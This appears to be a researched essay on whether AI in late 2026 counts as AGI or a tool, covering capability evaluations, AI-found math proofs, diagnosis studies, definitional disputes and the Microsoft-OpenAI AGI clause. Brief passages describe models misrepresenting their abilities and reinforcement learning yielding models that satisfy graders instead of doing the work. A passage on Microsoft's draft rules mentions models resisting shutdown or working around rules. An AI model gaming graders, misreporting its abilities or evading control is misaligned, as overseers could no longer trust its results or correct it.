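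### Judgement

In both Epoch's tests and the companies' data, the models do best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and their weak spots are in other kinds of work. Developers improve the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in mathematics and coding, where answers are quick and easy to check. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

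METR has begun to test this directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's results from November. METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. In another, they had to grade philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

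METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. But METR describes newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true, because a design can be competent without being one that experts want to use. The change in rating suggests fast progress, though it depends on a few people's opinions. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

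Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 shows the same unevenness. METR (2026) tested it before release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based partly on its strong results at making a small language model train faster. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

Judgement also includes knowing how far to trust one's own answer, and there has been clear progress on this. OpenAI found Astra about a third as likely as Sol to misrepresent what it could do. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the experiment at Epoch shows that Astra could still mistake its own error for a discovery.

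### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus cited a different kind of test when he replied to Huang's announcement in September. He and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had agreed on ten tasks as part of a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They would count success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, according to the AGI Society. In outline, an AI would have to:

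1. watch a new film, follow the plot and the characters' motives, and know when to laugh;
2. read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without citing imaginary cases;
6. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language;
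7. write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help;
8. write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, on the same terms;
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms;
10. translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The evidence is strongest for the fourth and tenth tasks. Astra mastered the games of ARC-AGI-3, although commercial video games require more. It also used the skill needed for the tenth task when it worked on formalising the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, but that task covers the whole literature rather than a single proof.

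Tasks involving films, novels, biographies, legal briefs and code are harder to judge because today's models can often do them, and the question is how consistently. A single impressive brief would prove little, since a lawyer who made up one in fifty of the cases they cited would be in serious trouble. To settle the question, someone would have to set a tolerable error rate and collect a large sample of work.

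If generous judges passed AI on all five of those tasks as well as on games and proofs, it would have seven, and it would still need one of the three prize-level tasks to reach eight. AI's best claim to the ninth task, a paradigm-shifting discovery, comes from mathematics, although judges might say that such a discovery has to do more than answer a question people had already asked, as proving a conjecture does. Either way, the pass mark requires something that hardly any human can do. Passing would be impressive evidence of generality, but failing by one task would not show that a system was less general than a person.

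### Do people fail these tests too?

Chen and colleagues usually reply to critics that people have the same shortcomings. That reply applies here too, since employees also miss deadlines and misread their own experiments. METR's time horizons are slightly unfair to AI because the human times come mainly from people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

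That correction is worth making, but it is small compared with the gap between METR-style estimates and the companies' own work. The reply is also weaker against Epoch's test, which uses tasks that Epoch's own employees already do. Their first drafts presumably need correcting too, so it would be fairer to grade some of those anonymously with the same rubric. But the employees eventually deliver finished work, and they learn from the corrections.

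People who say AGI exists also point out that gaps critics call fundamental often close. On ARC-AGI-3, models went from almost complete failure to nearly perfect scores in six months. Todd's complaint about simple websites already looks dated given Astra's score on OSWorld 2.0. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, when Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative".

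This is good evidence that language models have not reached a permanent limit, but the gaps may not all close at the same speed. The quickest gains have mostly come on tasks with definite answers, where developers can train against an automatic check. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. However, METR's finding about test design suggests that gains can also be quick on work that needs judgement, since it describes a large improvement within a year.

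The proto-AGI position is compatible with the gaps closing. Todd expects AI to "get much better again" and objects only to describing it as though it already had. Even if AI can run a year-long project in 2028, it cannot today, so an employer who needs one done now has to hire a person.

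## Can today's systems still be called narrow tools?

People who call today's AI proto-AGI accept that it is general in range. Others dispute this and call it a narrow tool. That phrase combines two claims, that the system's range is limited and that it serves its user's aims and has none of its own. A system that could do every job in an office would not be narrow, but it would still be a tool if it did only what people asked.

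### A hurricane model and a taxi driver

Some of the most useful AI of 2026 is narrow. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model that forecasts the weather, especially tropical cyclones. DeepMind trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 past storms. From the current state of the atmosphere, it predicts a storm's path, strength and wind structure up to 15 days ahead. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Each forecast takes less than a minute, so DeepMind now generates 1,000 scenarios for each storm. This helps forecasters spot rare but dangerous possibilities like the sudden strengthening of Hurricane Melissa in 2025.

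The weather model is narrow because it can't write an evacuation notice or explain to a mayor what a storm surge is. Human forecasters use it as a tool, reading its output and then deciding what warnings to issue.

The system that drives Waymo's robotaxis is just as narrow but harder to call a tool. The passenger chooses a destination and the system makes every decision on the way, which makes it an agent. It is also very good at driving. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. People can ask a chatbot about almost anything, but it is easier to call a tool because it does nothing until someone types the next question.

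### Is anybody's intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks no intelligence is general, including ours. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he called human generality "simply an illusion" on a podcast. His example was chess, which people play badly because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

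LeCun and three co-authors develop the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and that people fail to notice how many other tasks they are hopeless at. Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is good only by human standards, since it is no longer difficult to write a program that beats him. They also think it is circular to define generality as whatever people can do and then treat people as the model of it.

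Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agrees that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. In his view, a system is general if its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks that brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. He also finds it amazing that humans, who evolved to hunt and gather, could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

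Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so what they could do without those limits is irrelevant. They are right, because a 1980s home computer could also run any program given unlimited time and memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is better evidence that human learning is general. Evolution can't have selected anyone for aircraft design, so human learning extends well beyond the tasks that shaped it, even if it falls far short of covering every possible task.

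The paper also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems. But almost all of those problems have no pattern to learn, like predicting the next digit in a random string, and nobody needs them solved. So the theorem doesn't imply that a system good at law must be worse at chemistry. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. They warn that tasks can also compete for a model's capacity, and conclude that the same AI should not be used both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry.

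DeepMind's hurricane model is mixed evidence on whether today's systems are still narrow tools. It is specialized for hurricanes, and no chatbot comes close to matching it. But meteorologists used to need one kind of model for a storm's path, which depends on global air currents, and another for its strength, which depends on conditions near its core. DeepMind's single model predicts both better than the separate models did.

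Even if LeCun is right about people, language models aren't necessarily narrow in the ordinary sense. His argument puts them in the same category as us, and a language model still covers far more tasks than a hurricane model. He has separate objections to language models, which he considers essentially a dead end. In a talk described by Brown University (2026), he said that planning requires a world model, which predicts the results of an action, and that machines should learn one from images, video, sound and scientific data as well as text. But the dead-end claim is about how far language models can improve, so it could be true even if they are already general in range.

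### Are the models only the sum of their training?

A more direct argument for calling today's systems narrow is that they can do only what their training covers, so a model might look general only because it has picked up a great many narrow skills. LeCun likes to paraphrase the psychologist Jean Piaget's view that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 counts against this argument, though the games are small, which limits how much the result shows.

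Another argument is that models can do new things, but only in one family of tasks, those where a program can check the answer. These tasks suit reinforcement learning, and a deployed model can keep trying until an answer passes. Three mathematical results from the second half of 2026 test both arguments.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced that the Jacobian conjecture is false. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to move every point in a space to a new position. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to find a three-dimensional counterexample, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical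 Idea* and other outlets reported.

In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz used the proof-checking program Isabelle to confirm that a polynomial map disproves the conjecture. They report that the announcement of the map credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work that led to the map. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the map is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Claude therefore probably did something cleverer than trying candidates blindly, although people had chosen the question.

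The October result involved less human help. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a logic problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether *n* true-or-false switches can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. Trying every setting takes up to 2^*n* steps. Cleverer methods reduce the 2 to a smaller number, and the hypothesis held that no method could push that number below some fixed limit greater than 1. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a method that gets below any such limit, because the number falls towards 1 as *n* grows. An internal Claude model found the core of the method with no human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

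This is the clearest evidence against the idea that models only recombine what they have read. Computer scientists had based many other results on the hypothesis, so a model that had merely absorbed the views in its training text would have assumed it was true too.

In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as an ordinary paper. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers and confirmed it the next day.

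*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who says that people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch. He is answering the objection, which a sceptic could have made about earlier successes, that AI had solved famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Someone who knew less number theory might have got nowhere with the same model.

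The length of the proof also tests an objection that Goldfeder and colleagues take from a 2024 lecture by LeCun. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a small chance *e* of being wrong, and errors can't be repaired, the chance that all *n* tokens are right is (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. If each line of the Riemann proof had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance of getting all 17 million lines right would be (1 − 0.000001)^17,000,000, or about one in 24 million. Yet the proof is correct, because Lean rejects faulty steps and the author, human or machine, can then find the error and try again. The formula doesn't apply where mistakes can be caught and repaired, but it may still be a fair guide to long work in which nobody notices them.

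The three results therefore refute the claim that models can produce nothing new, but they don't refute the argument about checkable answers. Anyone can test the Jacobian map by calculation, and Lean can check the other two proofs line by line. Yudkowsky accepts the limitation, and expects the same methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". He thinks that includes improving AI itself, which is why he finds the result alarming. Testable tasks include mathematics, much of programming and part of AI research, so "narrow" seems the wrong word for a system that is good at all of them, even if it is good at nothing else.

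### Medical diagnosis

Diagnosis is further from mathematics, because the evidence is messy and a doctor may never learn whether a diagnosis was right. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its MAI-DxO system, which it had announced under the ambitious title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that most medical AI receives all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once, while MAI-DxO simulates a panel of experts who decide what to ask the patient, which tests to order and what to do next. The system revises its hypotheses as the answers come in.

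Microsoft's diagnostic AI, MAI-DxO, was right on 83% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). On more ordinary emergency cases, it was 1.7 times as accurate as the doctors, according to *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The same article adds that cases as hard as the journal's usually go to specialists or to teams from several departments, neither of which the study tested. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), reported that the system was four times as accurate as experienced physicians, so the size of the advantage depends a good deal on the comparison.

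The study is weaker evidence against the checkable-answers argument than it first appears, because each of the journal's cases came with a known diagnosis that the researchers could use to mark the system right or wrong. A doctor in a clinic has no known diagnosis to check against, and many patients turn out to have nothing seriously wrong with them.

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center ran a test closer to ordinary practice. They gave an OpenAI reasoning model actual cases from the hospital's emergency department and graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. But the patients had already been treated, so nobody had to act on the model's advice.

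A third study found a weakness in a part of the job that is harder to mark. A team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 language models on 29 standard cases during 2025. All of the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. But they did poorly at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms before settling on one. This roughly fits the checkable-answers argument. Models released since the study may well do better.

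Medicine also bears on LeCun's case for specialists, because Goldfeder and colleagues name it as a field in which developers should build the strongest specialists they can. MAI-DxO is a specialised product, but much of its skill comes from the general models Microsoft built it on. According to IT之家, the study's data show that much of its improvement came from better underlying models, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. Microsoft's way of coordinating the models also helped, adding 11 percentage points on average in the 2025 version.

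### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that advanced AI could consist of many such services. He observed that studies of superintelligence had mostly imagined a single rational agent pursuing its goals, but he thought the way engineers develop AI suggested something else.

*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides for a workshop that January, sets out the reasoning. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks, or provide services. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can gradually take it over. People can then have a new service built for whatever task comes up, which makes the services general as a whole even if each one is limited. In an earlier EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler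 said that in this picture agents "are not central, they are products".

Companies now sell agents as products, and MAI-DxO looks a lot like one of Drexler's services. But Drexler expected generality to come from a collection of services, and much of it has appeared within single models. The same language model can review a contract and fix a program. The agent's job is still limited, because someone sets the task, decides which tools the agent may use and stops it at the end. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, which later revisited the framework, takes language models into account and still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

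In his slides, Drexler describes the framework as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". People who call AI a tool often leave it unclear whether they are describing what it is or saying what it should be.

### Is "tool" a description or an instruction?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explicitly offer their title as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, rather than as something like a separate species, and on this view it matters little whether AGI has arrived. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI, and think that poorly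 controlled systems will make too many mistakes to be worth using in business.

This describes how people mostly use agents. A person sets the task, and the agent works on it until it finishes or someone stops it. Chen and colleagues, who think AGI already exists, agreed that the models of early 2026 did not form independent goals.

The term "narrow tool" fits less well when one considers how an agent carries out a task. Someone who gives an agent a goal leaves it many of the choices about how to reach that goal, and it may make choices nobody wanted. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Presumably neither the passengers nor Waymo wanted the cars to do this. A general agent with access to a company's email, files and bank account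 can go wrong in many more ways than Waymo's system, which can only misdrive a car.

Reinforcement learning trains a model to earn high scores, but the behavior that earns them is not always what the user would have wanted. A model that learned to satisfy the grader instead of doing the work would have acquired something like an aim of its own that nobody intended. Its results might look excellent as long as that aim coincided with what the user wanted.

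Microsoft's draft code of conduct recommends that its models rank human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Nobody would write such rules for a spreadsheet, because they make sense only for a system that might otherwise resist or evade them. As of September, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

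Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that cars need brakes and houses need circuit breakers, yet cars and wiring are still ordinary tools. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI can't be a tool if it needs safeguards. But a car's brakes work whatever the engine is doing, whereas a rule learned in training works only if the model follows it in situations its developers never tested. Limits built into the harness, such as a block on sending money without a person's approval, are more like brakes. A company that wants its agents to remain tools would be wise to use both kinds of safeguard, and to rely more on the limits that don't depend on the model following them.

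## How much of the disagreement is only about the word?

People who call the same model a tool, a proto-AGI or an AGI often agree about much of what it can do, so they may be arguing only about a word. Philosophers call a dispute verbal when the two sides accept the same facts and differ only over how to describe them.

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), illustrates a verbal dispute with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north, east, south and then west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, beside it and then behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to disagree about.

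### Banning the word

Chalmers proposes a test for harder cases. The two sides stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about. The sentence must be part of the original dispute, meaning that if reasonable people came to agree on whether it is true, they should also come to agree on the original claim. If such a sentence exists, the dispute is at least partly about facts. Otherwise it is wholly verbal, unless the banned word is so basic that the issue can't be stated without it. "AGI" isn't that basic, since people have defined it in other words from the start.

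Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that AGI exists "by reasonable standards". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims mistake high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, for real-world flexibility.

Several apparent disagreements disappear if neither side uses the terms "AGI", "general intelligence" and "human-level intelligence". Both sides accept that the models do very well on difficult exams. Chen and colleagues also concede that the models of early 2026 formed no independent goals and needed far more text than a child does. Critics who cite those two facts therefore disagree with Chen and colleagues about what the label requires, not about the models.

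The dispute is partly factual, because Chen and Marcus still disagree about one sentence that doesn't use the word "AGI": "Models that do this well on tests can also do most of the ordinary, open-ended mental work that people do." Chen has to accept something like it, because his definition covers almost all human cognitive tasks. Marcus expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". The sentence also passes Chalmers's final check. If Marcus came to believe it, he would have little reason left to withhold the label, and if Chen came to doubt it, he could hardly keep claiming that models can do almost all of those tasks.

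The word "can" in that sentence is also ambiguous. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can work independently for 12 hours if a 50% success rate is enough, but for only 70 minutes if 80% is required. Two people could accept both figures and still argue about whether Astra "can" do a day's work. Chalmers's remedy is to repeat the test on the new word, which here means banning "can" and stating a success rate instead.

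For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests giving each side's meaning of X its own subscript. Here, AGI₁ is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and AGI₂ is one that succeeds at eight of the ten tasks in Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Chen can accept that AGI₂ doesn't exist yet, since three of the ten tasks require prizewinning work that hardly any human could produce. But Chen and Marcus still disagree about whether AGI₁ exists yet.

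Dismissing the whole debate as semantics would therefore be wrong. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, a later philosophical paper, warns that this accusation carries a heavy burden of proof when people have worked out their positions carefully, because it implies that their care was pointless.

The quarrel between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis over whether any intelligence is general is easier to attribute to the word. Hassabis called LeCun "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder, yet both accept that any real mind has to specialise to some degree. They also seem to agree about today's machines. Fortune (2026) reported in January that both had separately said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

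People can also appear to agree only because they are using one word for different things. Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman both announced that AGI had arrived, without defining it. Siegler recounts that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". That is hard to restate without the word "AGI", so anyone trying to check it has little to go on.

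### The fuzzy cloud

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that the term "AGI" is no longer useful. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas rather than a single idea. The differences between those ideas hardly mattered when AI meant programs that read postcodes, caught card fraud or filtered spam, and "AGI" was a good way to refer to something much more capable.

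Today's systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. Toner imagines three people who use the term and think they are discussing the same thing. One means o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with tools. Another means an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain.

Her explanation is that AI's progress has been jagged. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a preschooler to a PhD graduate, it might have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. Suppose instead that AI matches people at mathematics in 2025, at learning new games in 2026 and at running year-long projects in 2030. Someone whose definition depends on learning games would date AGI to 2026, and someone who requires all three abilities would date it to 2030. From 2026 to 2030 they would disagree about whether AGI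 had arrived, though both would be right by their own definitions.

Researchers were using several definitions of AGI long before today's products existed. The history in jasmi.news includes the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's "employment test", which measures the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The result is a percentage, so the test would never have given a single date for AGI's arrival. A reader who commented on Toner's essay remembers AGI having a fairly standard meaning a decade ago, and blames people who find it useful to blur it. Some people do have that motive, but it doesn't explain why the earlier definitions differed.

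Huxiu, by contrast, argues that the size of the dispute shows AGI has not arrived, because the dispute would have ended if a system had crossed the threshold. This assumes one threshold that everybody would recognise. If Toner is right, people will go on arguing after a system has met any particular definition, just as the people in James's story argued about a man even though they had watched his every step.

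Needing a more precise definition of AGI now doesn't mean the concept was always empty. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to driving to the Bay Area. A driver starting from the other side of the country can use "the Bay Area" as a destination for days, and only near the end does it matter whether that means San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose. The comparison is a good answer to LeCun and his co-authors, who consider AGI a flawed concept and want to replace it with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", as The Decoder reports.

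Toner mostly agrees with Irving about the past, since she says that AGI "had a good run". But she thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and she would now rather name specific milestones. Irving's comparison to a car trip leaves out jaggedness, because all of a car arrives at once, while an AI system can reach the destination in mathematics and still be far from it in memory.

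### Where the label stands in late 2026

The table gives a verdict for each of the four main families of definition and for the view that range alone is enough. "Partly met" means systems meet the definition for only some of the abilities or tasks it covers.

| Definition | Test it implies | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range alone | Attempts almost anything a user can put into words | Met | Language models have done this since at least 2023 |
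| Economic | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not met | None of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff on any task |
| Cognitive | Matches a well-educated adult in all ten broad abilities | Partly met | GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics but zero for storing memories, and Hendrycks and colleagues list no newer model |
| Learning efficiency | Learns any skill a person can, as efficiently | Partly met | Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, but in small games with fixed rules, as ARC Prize notes |
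| Self-direction | Understands and controls itself, and learns to solve new problems | Not met | Chen and colleagues accept that the models of early 2026 formed no goals of their own |

Whether Astra meets an economic definition of AGI has to be judged from outside tests that cover a small part of the economy. OpenAI has its own test of professional work, GDPval, but published no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). OpenAI wrote the best-known economic definition of AGI, yet it announced the "AGI era" without reporting the result that would have been most relevant to that definition.

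Anyone who requires all ten abilities, as the definition strictly does, would give a cognitive verdict of "not met". Chen and colleagues would say "met", because they compare models with ordinary people instead of a checklist. The verdict on self-direction is the least certain, because there is no agreed test for self-understanding.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached a perfect score on the games only with the provider adapter. That score doesn't change the verdict on learning. The remaining doubts are about skills that the games don't test.

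### Who moved the goalposts?

Each side accuses the other of changing the definition to suit itself. The accusation against sceptics is older. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever a machine acquires an ability people thought was uniquely human, they dismiss that ability as merely mechanical. Scientific American gives the example of chess, which people saw as the epitome of thinking until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which they gave it much less importance. When GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, the result got little attention.

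Some of this changing of tests is ordinary learning. People used chess as a test because they assumed that any machine able to play it well could do much else. Deep Blue showed that this was false, so they were right to drop the test. The complaint about changing tests is fairer when someone adds a new requirement after each success without explaining why it should have mattered all along.

Marcus has a mixed record here. In 2020 he published simple problems that GPT-2 got wrong to argue that the field needed a different approach, and later models of much the same kind solved most of them. But he and Brundage agreed on their ten tasks at the end of 2024, well before Astra, so he can't have designed them to exclude it.

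ARC Prize keeps changing its tests and says it will continue to, because each one is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. It has replaced tests that became too easy but kept the same definition of AGI, a distinction that is easy to miss in a headline.

Companies face the opposite charge. Musser says the field used to redraw the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart, but AI labs have lately been trying to collapse it. OpenAI's charter requires systems that "outperform" humans at "most" economically valuable work. A later formulation by Sam Altman, quoted in jasmi.news, describes a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". A system that matched people in twenty fields and was useless in the rest would meet Altman's definition but not the charter's. By September 2026, Brockman was calling AGI a spiritual concept.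 Shortly before Astra's release, Altman had called the term extremely vague and come close to dismissing it as irrelevant marketing, according to a second Huxiu article, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026).

Judging by those statements, OpenAI has made its definition of AGI easier to meet, whatever its reasons. jasmi.news finds a similar shift across the field towards definitions that are easier to measure and achieve. Not all of this shift is self-serving, since a definition isn't much use if nobody can measure whether a system meets it.

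Forrester stresses that it has kept its definition fixed for 13 months, and accuses the industry of extending its own. But Forrester's definition was easy to meet from the beginning, because its "competent AGI" needs close supervision and works in a specific domain.

### The disagreements that survive

Two large factual questions would remain even if everyone stopped using the word "AGI". One is how far skill at well-defined tasks carries over to messy ones. In figures the AGI Society collected, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, and 41.4% on AutomationBench's office work. The gap suggests that the skill may carry over only partly, although scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable.

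Huxiu describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco, where it fell behind on the rent, granted staff leave too freely and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Many human owners also lose money on a new shop, so a fair test would need many shops, some of them run by people. Marcus expects Astra to do best where answers are easy to verify. If skills transfer well, its success at work that is hard to verify should rise soon after its success at mathematics, and people can check whether it does.

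The other question is whether current methods can close the remaining gaps. In the spring of 2026, Brockman said OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models can go, and that they would go all the way to AGI (Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). LeCun and Hassabis had said the opposite at Davos a few months earlier. This is a real disagreement about what engineers will be able to build, and billions of dollars depend on it.

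The disagreement could still turn into another argument about words. LeCun thinks planning requires a world model, and the rules Astra wrote for itself in the ARC games look rather like one. Brockman could count that as a success for text models, while Marcus already sees it as vindicating the symbolic methods he has long recommended. A bet between the two sides should therefore avoid the terms "text model" and "current methods" too. It should instead describe the machine, for example as a model whose parameters stay fixed after release and which has only notes and software tools to help it. It should also name a job, such as running that shop at a profit for a year, and a date.

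## What has depended on declaring that AGI exists?

For nearly seven years, a good deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. Under Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, some of Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI had built AGI, so the companies needed a way to decide when that had happened. They first left the decision to OpenAI's board, then used a profit test, and then a panel of experts. In April 2026 they abandoned these methods and used dates instead.

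### The Microsoft clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied computing infrastructure in exchange for access to its technology, as The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* recounts. The deal excluded AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes OpenAI's announcement, which offered to license only "some of our pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI's board determined that the company had achieved AGI, OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access. According to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, the clause was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of any abilities that emerged, but it also gave OpenAI leverage in any renegotiation.

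The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the Musk v. Altman trial. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* shows that the contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. But when OpenAI announced the deal in 2019, it described AGI as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one person. OpenAI was therefore already using two standards, since a system could outperform typical workers at most jobs without being a world expert in anything.

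In 2023 the companies reportedly added a financial test, under which AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. As of December 2024, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

This test protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could hardly cut Microsoft off until expected profits were large enough to pay the early investors in full. But it is a poor measure of generality. A narrow system might pass by discovering one very profitable family of drugs, while a general system might fail because competitors had driven prices down. The words "able to generate" also left room for argument, since someone would have had to forecast the profits.

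It is unclear how much Microsoft stood to lose from a declaration of AGI. A source told The Information, the news site that reported the profit test, that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. In January, Microsoft (2025) said its rights to OpenAI's technology would last for the duration of the contract, through 2030. If a declaration could not have ended those rights early, Microsoft had less to lose than the clause's wording suggests.

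Microsoft still wanted to remove the AGI clause. In June 2025, The Decoder relayed a report that Microsoft was withholding approval of OpenAI's corporate restructuring for that reason. OpenAI needed the approval and could have lost up to $10 billion if the restructuring wasn't completed by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*.

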